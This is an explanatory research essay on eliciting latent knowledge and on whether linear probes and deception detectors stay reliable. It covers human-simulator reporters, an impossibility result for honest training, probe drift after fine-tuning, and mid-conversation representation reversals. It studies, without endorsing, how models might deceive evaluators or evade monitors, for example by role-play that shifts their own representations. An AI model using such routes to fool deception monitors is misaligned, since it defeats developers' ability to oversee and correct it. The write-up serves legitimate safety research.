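The builder first proposes ways to get better labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitated this observer would get the case wrong. But a reporter that checked all 100 weaknesses would get it right and still be a human simulator, because it would miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

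AI assistants could help people learn the physics first. The breaker replies that training a network may take far fewer resources than anything resembling science for acquiring some kinds of knowledge, so people might not be able to keep up with a practical amount of resources. The builder then proposes to search directly for the change in people's picture of the world that would best help them predict the video. But the best picture might not include diamonds or robbers, so people who adopted it could predict the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the vault.

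Christiano and colleagues treat this ontology mismatch as the hard case. A predictor might use atoms where people use solid objects, although they consider such a clean mismatch unlikely. It might predict social trends from principles that don't involve what individuals want or believe. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which much of the computation doesn't correspond to any concept people would recognise.

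*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doesn't treat even this case as hopeless. If aliens gave us the code that simulates our universe, we might find everyday objects in it within only a few years, and the right correspondence might be obvious once we had found it. But expecting that people would probably recognise it isn't yet a procedure, and the paper's goal is a procedure that works for any predictor.

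### Penalising long reporters

If better labels can't separate the two reporters, training could favour one of them for its structure. One proposal is to penalise complexity by minimising

(error on the labelled questions) + λ × (length of the reporter's description),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both reporters have zero error, so the shorter one wins. The human simulator has to describe everything people know about the world and how they reason from it. The direct translator only has to say how the predictor represents each human concept, which sounds much shorter.

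The breaker points out that the human simulator's length depends only on people, while the direct translator's length depends on the predictor and has no obvious limit. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, where the predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, but the human simulator only has to store the rules for how the objects behave.

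As an invented example, suppose there are five kinds of object, the rules take 2,000 bits, and a pattern takes one bit per cell. If each pattern has 100 cells, the direct translator needs 500 bits, which is fewer than the rules take, but if each has 1,000 cells, it needs 5,000, which is more. The rules would also get longer as the objects grew, but more slowly.

The linear representation hypothesis would rule out this counterexample. If a direction in the predictor's activations represents "the diamond is in the vault", then the direct translator for that question is a linear probe. The probe needs one weight for each entry of the activation vector, however complicated the rest of the network is. A few thousand weights are almost certainly shorter than a description of human reasoning.

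However, the human simulator may have a shortcut too, because a predictor that forecasts what people do already contains a model of people, which the reporter could reuse. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but focus on human simulators that model people from scratch, because that counterexample is more general. Limiting the reporter to a linear probe prevents it from modelling people from scratch, but not from reusing a conclusion the predictor has already computed.

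Another proposal is to penalise reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs the finished video, while the direct translator needs only the stages up to the point where the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond. Reading a truth probe from an earlier layer is a similar idea, and it helped in the experiments with allies and rivals.

Here the breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it. A bad reporter could answer "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it was certain. It would sometimes finish earlier than an honest reporter, and if this ever reduced computation in training, the penalty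 would favour the bad reporter.

### How demanding the standard should be

The main argument for the worst-case standard is that an assumption can be true of today's models and false of later ones. Christiano and colleagues fear that methods that work on models with human-level ability could fail soon after models pass that level, with little warning and too little time to replace them. Experiments on representations can't rule this out, because they all use existing models. Working on simple imagined cases also lets researchers test many ideas on paper in the time one experiment would take.

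The main argument against the standard is that it may require solving cases that never arise. Christiano and colleagues describe an optimistic view on which ontology mismatch never becomes a problem in practice, and either training on easy questions or interpretability is enough. In their game, they give little weight to how likely a failure is. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano says he treats a failure story as plausible until someone proves it implausible, which he calls "a pretty low bar".

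In another exchange in those comments, one commenter points out that most possible bridges would fall down, yet real bridges rarely do, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Another replies that engineers know how to design a bridge that stays up, but nobody can yet do the same for a powerful AI. The same disagreement applies to representations. Most conceivable networks may be unreadable, but developers train a narrow range of networks on human data. Nobody has yet shown that this keeps the important features readable.

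A worst-case solution may also be impossible. In 2021, Christiano put the chance of finding one at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. He argued that even failure could be useful, because it might show which empirical assumptions any working method needs.

The standard rightly requires anyone who assumes readable representations in a guarantee about future models to say which models the assumption covers and why it should still hold after further training. It seems too strict for choosing a monitor for one existing model, because a developer can test the assumption on that model, at least for features with known labels, and doesn't need it to hold for every possible network.

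### Natural abstractions as a way out

The complexity counterexample may not be a problem in practice if the natural abstractions hypothesis is right that capable learners converge on roughly human concepts. The direct translator becomes very long only if the predictor's concepts are far from ours, so convergence would limit its length in practice, though not in the worst case. Science might also be easy enough that people with AI assistants could learn whatever the predictor knows. They could then judge its plans directly, and a reporter would only save them effort.

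Convergence on human concepts might not last. With unlimited computing power, the best way to predict what happens in a room would be to simulate every molecule, which requires no abstractions. Human concepts may therefore be most useful at some intermediate level of ability, and the most dangerous models could be past it. Even if experiments showed that concepts became more human as models grew, the trend could later reverse. This argument is weakened by the fact that real predictors have limited computing power and will always need summaries of some kind, but those summaries may not match human concepts.

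Eliciting latent knowledge is one of the main intended uses of the natural abstractions framework. In the vault, the observables would be frames of video. Many frames show the diamond, so its appearance is redundant information. Suppose the diamond might have a tiny scratch. The predictor would normally predict that a scratch visible in the morning will still be visible in the afternoon. But at noon, a screen showing a flawless diamond covers the camera. A scratch in the morning frames is now no evidence about the afternoon frames, so the afternoon diamond is a different abstraction from the morning one. A tool that could find the predictor's abstractions might detect the change.

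A screen that reproduced the scratch would defeat this test. The known calculation also returns a single summary that mixes the diamond, the walls and the lighting, and there is no finished method for separating them.

The most serious problem is that a predictor that only has to forecast the picture on the screen may never compute what happens to the actual diamond. The presence condition would then fail, because the activations would contain no answer to elicit. One could perhaps run the predictor's model of physics forward to find out what happens off camera, but that is much harder than reading an activation because one would first have to extract that model.

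### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that part of the problem remains even without ontology mismatch, when the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show how variables affect one another and mark which ones are an agent's decisions or rewards.

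They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the agent's best guess. In symbols, the answer y to a question about the variable Y is honest if

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ,

where P stands for the agent's own probabilities. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. But the two coincide, under some technical conditions, for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. This suggests rewarding true answers as a way to train honest agents.

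The difficulty is that developers can reward only what an evaluator judges to be true. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent and the developers use the same variables, and every question refers clearly to one of them.
- The agent is not mistaken about what it observes.
- The agent earns reward by giving the answer that the evaluator considers most probable.
- The evaluator is always right under the training conditions, but makes mistakes under some other condition.
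- The training method is indifferent between agents that earn the highest expected reward under every training condition, so it could produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. An evaluation simulator always gives the answer that the evaluator believes. If the evaluator is a person, it is called a human simulator.

An example from Friedl and colleagues illustrates the idea of the proof. An agent learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer evaluates its answers. The engineer is always right about the training examples but would miss subtle bugs in code written to fool people. Because the engineer's answer always matches the true answer in training, the same policies are optimal for the goal of giving the true answer and the goal of giving the engineer's answer. An agent that always gives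 the engineer's answer therefore earns the highest possible reward in training, and an indifferent method may produce it. When this agent later sees code with a bug the engineer would miss, it says that the code is correct, even if it thinks the code probably has a bug.

Predictable mistakes in training make the result worse. If the engineer always approves code with a certain kind of bug, an agent that reports the bug loses reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that any agent earning the highest reward must then be an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful because an agent can't learn to copy them.

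The main theorem depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods may favour some solutions over others, and they could happen to favour honest ones. The theorem shows only that nobody can be certain training won't produce an evaluation simulator, not how often it would. Penalties on complexity or computation are meant to break the indifference, so a method that uses them need not satisfy the assumption. The paper's title is therefore broader than its result, which concerns methods that judge an agent only by its behaviour.

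### What reading the internals would have to add

Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a function that assigns a policy to every condition, so two networks that always behave alike count as the same agent, whatever they compute internally. Their theorem does not cover methods that choose between agents by their activations. They suggest feedback based on interpretability as future work.

But access to activations isn't enough to solve the problem, because the reporter in the vault example has that access and may still be a human simulator. The same argument applies if we treat the reporter as the agent and the predictor's activations as part of what it observes, provided that training doesn't favor any one of the reporters that fit the labels. A developer needs a way to choose between those reporters and a reason to think the chosen one tracks the truth. A representation hypothesis would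 have to provide that reason.

The linear representation hypothesis doesn't by itself ensure that a probe will track whether there is a diamond in the vault. To forecast the video, the predictor has to work out whether the camera will show a convincing diamond, so it may well store that as a direction too. In the training data, the camera shows a diamond exactly when there is one in the vault. The two properties are therefore perfectly aliased, as the true bit and the called-for answer are on ally trials, and a linear probe fitted on the labels could follow either one.

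A stronger assumption would help, namely that the truth is a direction at the chosen layer and the evaluator's belief is not. No linear probe there could then be an exact evaluation simulator, although it might still track some other property that fits the labels. This assumption seems doubtful for language models, which learn from text full of people's beliefs and often receive further training on people's approval. The natural abstractions hypothesis has a similar gap, because "what a person would conclude" may be as natural an abstraction as the fact itself. Without the assumption of shared variables, the hypothesis would also have to imply that the network has something for the word "diamond" to refer to.

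## Whether a model could break a representation hypothesis only where it deceives

Even a representation hypothesis with very few exceptions could fail for the feature a deception detector needs. If a network stored all but 100 of its million features as directions, a researcher who tested 1,000 features at random would have about a 90% chance of finding no exception. The result would look like strong support for the linear representation hypothesis.

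A single feature can also have exceptions among its inputs. Suppose one entry of a model's activations is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but the signs reverse whenever the model deceives someone. If it deceives in 100 of a million episodes, a linear probe on that entry is right 99.99% of the time and wrong in every deceptive episode. Lee and colleagues' definition of linear representation limits only the average loss, so if the loss counts errors, this feature meets the definition at any tolerance of 0.01% or more.

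The coverage condition excludes both cases, because it requires the hypothesis to hold where deception would occur. The known exceptions follow patterns, such as the link between frequency and linear maps mentioned earlier. If they fell at random, any particular feature would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an exception, which would be a small worry. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measured the link for 25 factual relations. The quality of a relation's linear map correlated at 0.82 with how often its subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. Maps became reliably good above an average of about 1,000 joint appearances in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. The OLMo thresholds held at every stage of training the researchers checked. Some relations below the thresholds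 also had good maps, and three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on size.

Exceptions can therefore cluster by frequency. Whether they could also cluster around deception depends on why networks use linear codes.

### Why linear codes arise

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, trace linear codes to the way models learn to predict the next token. In their simplified account, a text fixes the values of some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, and the next word, "king" or "queen", settles it. Under the softmax equation given earlier, the odds between two words depend only on the difference between their vectors:

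ln [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = h(x) · (u(king) − u(queen)).

Suppose that in each text that leaves gender open, the model gives every pair of male and female words the same male-to-female odds. Then u(king) − u(queen) and u(man) − u(woman) have the same dot product with the activation for each of those texts. Gender therefore has a single direction, except that the two differences may disagree in directions in which those activations have no component.

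Equal odds are a strict requirement, which holds when the concepts are independent of one another. Jiang and colleagues' second argument doesn't need it. When a text does fix the gender, the wrong word should have a probability of zero, but softmax can only approach zero by making the difference in scores larger and larger. Let f₁ be the activation for a text that fixes a concept as present and f₀ the activation for one that fixes it as absent. If both stay fixed, the relevant part of the loss for a pair of words whose vectors differ by Δ is

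e^(−Δ·f₁) + e^(Δ·f₀).

Every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of f₁ to Δ and subtracts a multiple of f₀, so the starting point matters less and less. For example, if f₁ = (1, 0), f₀ = (0, 1) and the steps are very small, differences that start at (3, 0) and (0, 2) both reach about (6.9, −6.9) after 1,000 units of training time. The differences for all the concept's pairs therefore end up pointing the same way. Jiang and colleagues also prove that when the activations train together with the word vectors, from suitable starting values, f₁ − f₀ ends up along the same direction.

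These theorems cover a small part of the prediction problem because they deal with two texts, one concept and only the last layer. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between the differences for a concept was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2-7B, the difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned better with the corresponding difference between words than with unrelated concepts, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

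The argument for earlier layers is less formal. Attention and the MLP both begin by multiplying the activation by a matrix, which computes weighted sums of its entries, just as a linear probe does. If one layer stores a feature along a direction, a later layer can pick it out in a single step. A feature whose sign depends on the context takes extra computation to decode. This makes linear codes convenient, but an MLP can decode many other kinds, and the curved codes described earlier show that networks sometimes use them.

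Both accounts describe how a model trained to predict text tends to represent the concepts that help it do so. They don't guarantee that a feature will keep its format when developers start training the model for something else.

### What behaviour can fix

Good behaviour doesn't determine the format either, because networks with equal outputs can have different internals. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how different they can be. If models give exactly the same next-token probabilities on every text, then under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in all of them or in none, even if their activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

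This is of limited help with deception because the models have to agree on every text, including those on which one of them would deceive. A model that matches an honest one only during tests doesn't meet that condition. Nielsen and colleagues showed that near agreement isn't enough.

The theorem also covers only the part of the final activation that affects the output. Suppose an activation is (s, v), and every token's vector has the same second entry. Then v adds the same amount to every token's score, and softmax cancels it out. Two models could output identical probabilities while one of them stores something in v that the other doesn't.

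One of the linear properties in *All or None* holds if a linear probe can predict whether a model would answer "yes" or "no" to a question added to the text, such as "Is the text written in English?" If the question were "Is this reply deceptive?", a deceptive model would presumably answer "no" when it mattered, so even a probe that predicted its answers perfectly would be useless for detecting deception.

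### Drift under ordinary training

An exception for deception could arise in three ways. Ordinary training could change how the model stores the feature, training that uses a detector's output could favour features the detector misses, or the model could make the change itself. Researchers have measured the first most directly.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes on two small models, froze the probes, and tested them again after routine updates to the models. The probes detected harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Some updates were quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

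| Update | Probes whose AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Probes with an AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones.

A small fall in AUROC can come with a larger drop in detection at the strict thresholds a monitor needs. The median AUROC of the probes for harmful prompts fell by only 0.024, but at a 1% false positive rate, the median share of harmful prompts they caught fell by 10 percentage points.

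The information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Probes that Duan refitted on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Realigning the activations without using any labels was enough in all 111 cases that needed a repair.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning harmed probes much more than quantization did. On Qwen2.5-3B, probes built from XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests, lost about 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC after the model was trained on refusals. Duan's most stable probes came from the same set. The two studies used different models and training data, so a developer probably can't tell from a probe's topic alone whether it will still work after an update.

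Neither study tested a deception probe. The closest result comes from Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), whom *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites. They trained four models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are given for answers that can be checked automatically. Although the training never targeted the deception probe, the probe's average AUROC on inputs from outside the original setting fell to 0.376. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.261.

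The game with allies and rivals showed that a score below 0.5 doesn't prove that the information is gone, but Jayabahu doesn't claim that this ambiguity explains Taufeeque's result. In three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B on the ally and rival game, the probe fitted on ally trials collapsed at the final layer only as the model came close to lying on every rival trial. The truth remained readable in the middle layers throughout. If drift during other kinds of training follows the same pattern, a probe could pass its checks for most of a training run and fail near the end.

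Duan's repair without labels is encouraging, but a realignment fitted only on texts where the model is honest may not work on texts where it deceives. The matrix T for moving a probe between models has the same limitation.

### Drift within a conversation

Representations can also change while the weights stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions together with each possible answer. They fitted a logistic regression probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Then they placed the questions at different points in a conversation and calculated

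margin = Σ [score(correct answer) − score(incorrect answer)],

where the sum runs over the questions. A negative margin means that the probe rates the incorrect answers as more factual overall.

In the first test, a short conversation, the user declares that it is "opposite day" and asks for false answers. The margin became negative within a few turns. This was probably caused by the same aliasing as in the game with allies and rivals, so Lampinen and colleagues fitted new probes on examples from both ordinary prompts and opposite day.

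The new probes still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious, and in another it explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. After these conversations, the margin for general science questions was about the same as at the start, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic was negative. The model's answers changed similarly. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% on general facts, but from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras.

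This is close to the selective exception described at the start of the section. A developer who tested the probe on science questions during the conversation would find that it still worked, even though it was wrong about the one subject the model was now saying false things about.

The cause seems to be role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model believes. Replaying scripts written by other models had much the same effect as a conversation Gemma took part in. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Plainly fictional stories had much less effect, and one about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the readings.

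This interpretation fits the results well, but the probe's failure still matters. A model that sincerely plays a role may not be deceiving anyone, yet a developer would still want to know that its statements are false. The probe may be tracking what the current character would assert, and opposite day was too narrow an exception to distinguish this from tracking truth. If so, a liar who stays in character would be hard for the probe to detect.

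The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and there was little change in the 4-billion version. Larger models may therefore be more prone to these changes, though this evidence comes from one model family. Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, and they can't rule out that asking a question itself shifts the representation. They also read the activations after the answer was in place, so they couldn't test directly whether the model used these representations to choose it.

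### Selection, and what a model could do itself

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training on a lie detector's verdicts can make a model more honest, but can also produce a model whose lies the detector misses.

The remaining possibility is that a model causes the exception itself. Its activations depend on its context as well as its weights, and in a long conversation the model writes much of that context. It could therefore shift its own representations by writing text that leads it to adopt a role. The results on conversations make this plausible, but they aren't evidence that a model has done it to avoid detection. To do it deliberately, a model would need to know roughly what a probe measures and control its activations well enough to change that measurement without making its answer worse.

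### The argument from use

The strongest reason to doubt that any of this would hide deception completely is that a model still has to use the information it hides. To keep a lie consistent, it has to track what is true and what its listener knows, so later layers must be able to use this information. Those layers begin by computing weighted sums, so a linear probe should also be able to recover some of it.

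The measurements support only part of this argument. Duan's and Jayabahu's refitted probes show that information often remains linearly readable after training has changed a model, but not that the model uses that information. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, he told a model to deceive rivals and steered it along two truth directions at varying strengths. On trials where the bit was 1, steering along the direction that predicted the truth more accurately moved the share of truthful answers between 36.5% and 52.4%. Steering along the other direction, which was fitted only on ally trials and predicted the truth less accurately, moved it between 16.1% and 92.9%. Even this larger effect could come from pushing the model towards one answer rather than changing what it took to be true.

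A model can also use information without encoding it the same way in every context. In the example where the signs reverse during deception, a later layer can correct for the reversal if it also has access to whether the model is deceiving. The model loses nothing, but a probe fitted on honest episodes gets every deceptive one wrong. The argument from use is therefore a good reason to expect the information to be present, but a weaker reason to expect an existing probe to find it.

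### The argument from cost

An unusual code might also make a model less capable, because the extra decoding takes up parts of the network that could do something else. Training should favour a simpler code. No experiment described here measures this effect for deception. The nearest evidence is Merullo and colleagues' finding that the model recalled facts more accurately for relations with better linear maps. But common facts are both easier to learn and more likely to have linear maps, so the correlation doesn't show that a nonlinear code makes recall worse. The small recurrent networks with onion codes still did their task well.

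If deception is rare, using an unusual code for it may raise the average loss too little to matter. If the code raised the loss by 1% on one input in 10,000, and all inputs had the same loss to begin with, the average loss would rise by one part in a million. Training would exert almost no pressure to remove the code.

For the same reason, though, ordinary training would put little pressure on a model to create a special code for deception. The model would more likely reuse the features it already has for tracking facts and other people's beliefs, which help it predict a lot of ordinary text. This seems to be the better version of the argument based on the resources a special code would require. It gives some reason to expect rare deception to have the same format as common features, as long as nothing in training specifically rewards a different one.

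### Weights and the use of detectors in training

A model doesn't choose its own weights when developers train it, so it is much less likely to deliberately redesign its internal representations than the word "hiding" suggests. It could still influence its weights indirectly through its behavior during training, but it can't inspect that process in detail. This argument doesn't apply to drift, which can happen without anyone intending it, or to changes within a conversation, which don't alter the weights.

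Developers can also keep detectors out of training. Cundy and Gleave report that this is the usual practice for lie detectors, because of the concern that using them in training would teach models to fool them. They expect the practice to become less common as deception gets harder for human labellers to identify, since a detector is cheaper than careful human checking. The separation is only partial if a developer keeps retraining a model until the detector stops flagging it, because the detector then influences the result even though no training step uses it.

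Keeping a detector out of training removes one source of pressure against it, but the probes studied by Duan and by Taufeeque and colleagues got worse without that pressure. Duan recommends that developers recheck their monitors by default after fine-tuning. This is easy for harmful prompts, because the same labelled prompts work on the updated model. It is harder for deception, because a prompt that made the old model lie may not make the new one lie, so the developer has to find and label deceptive episodes again after every update.
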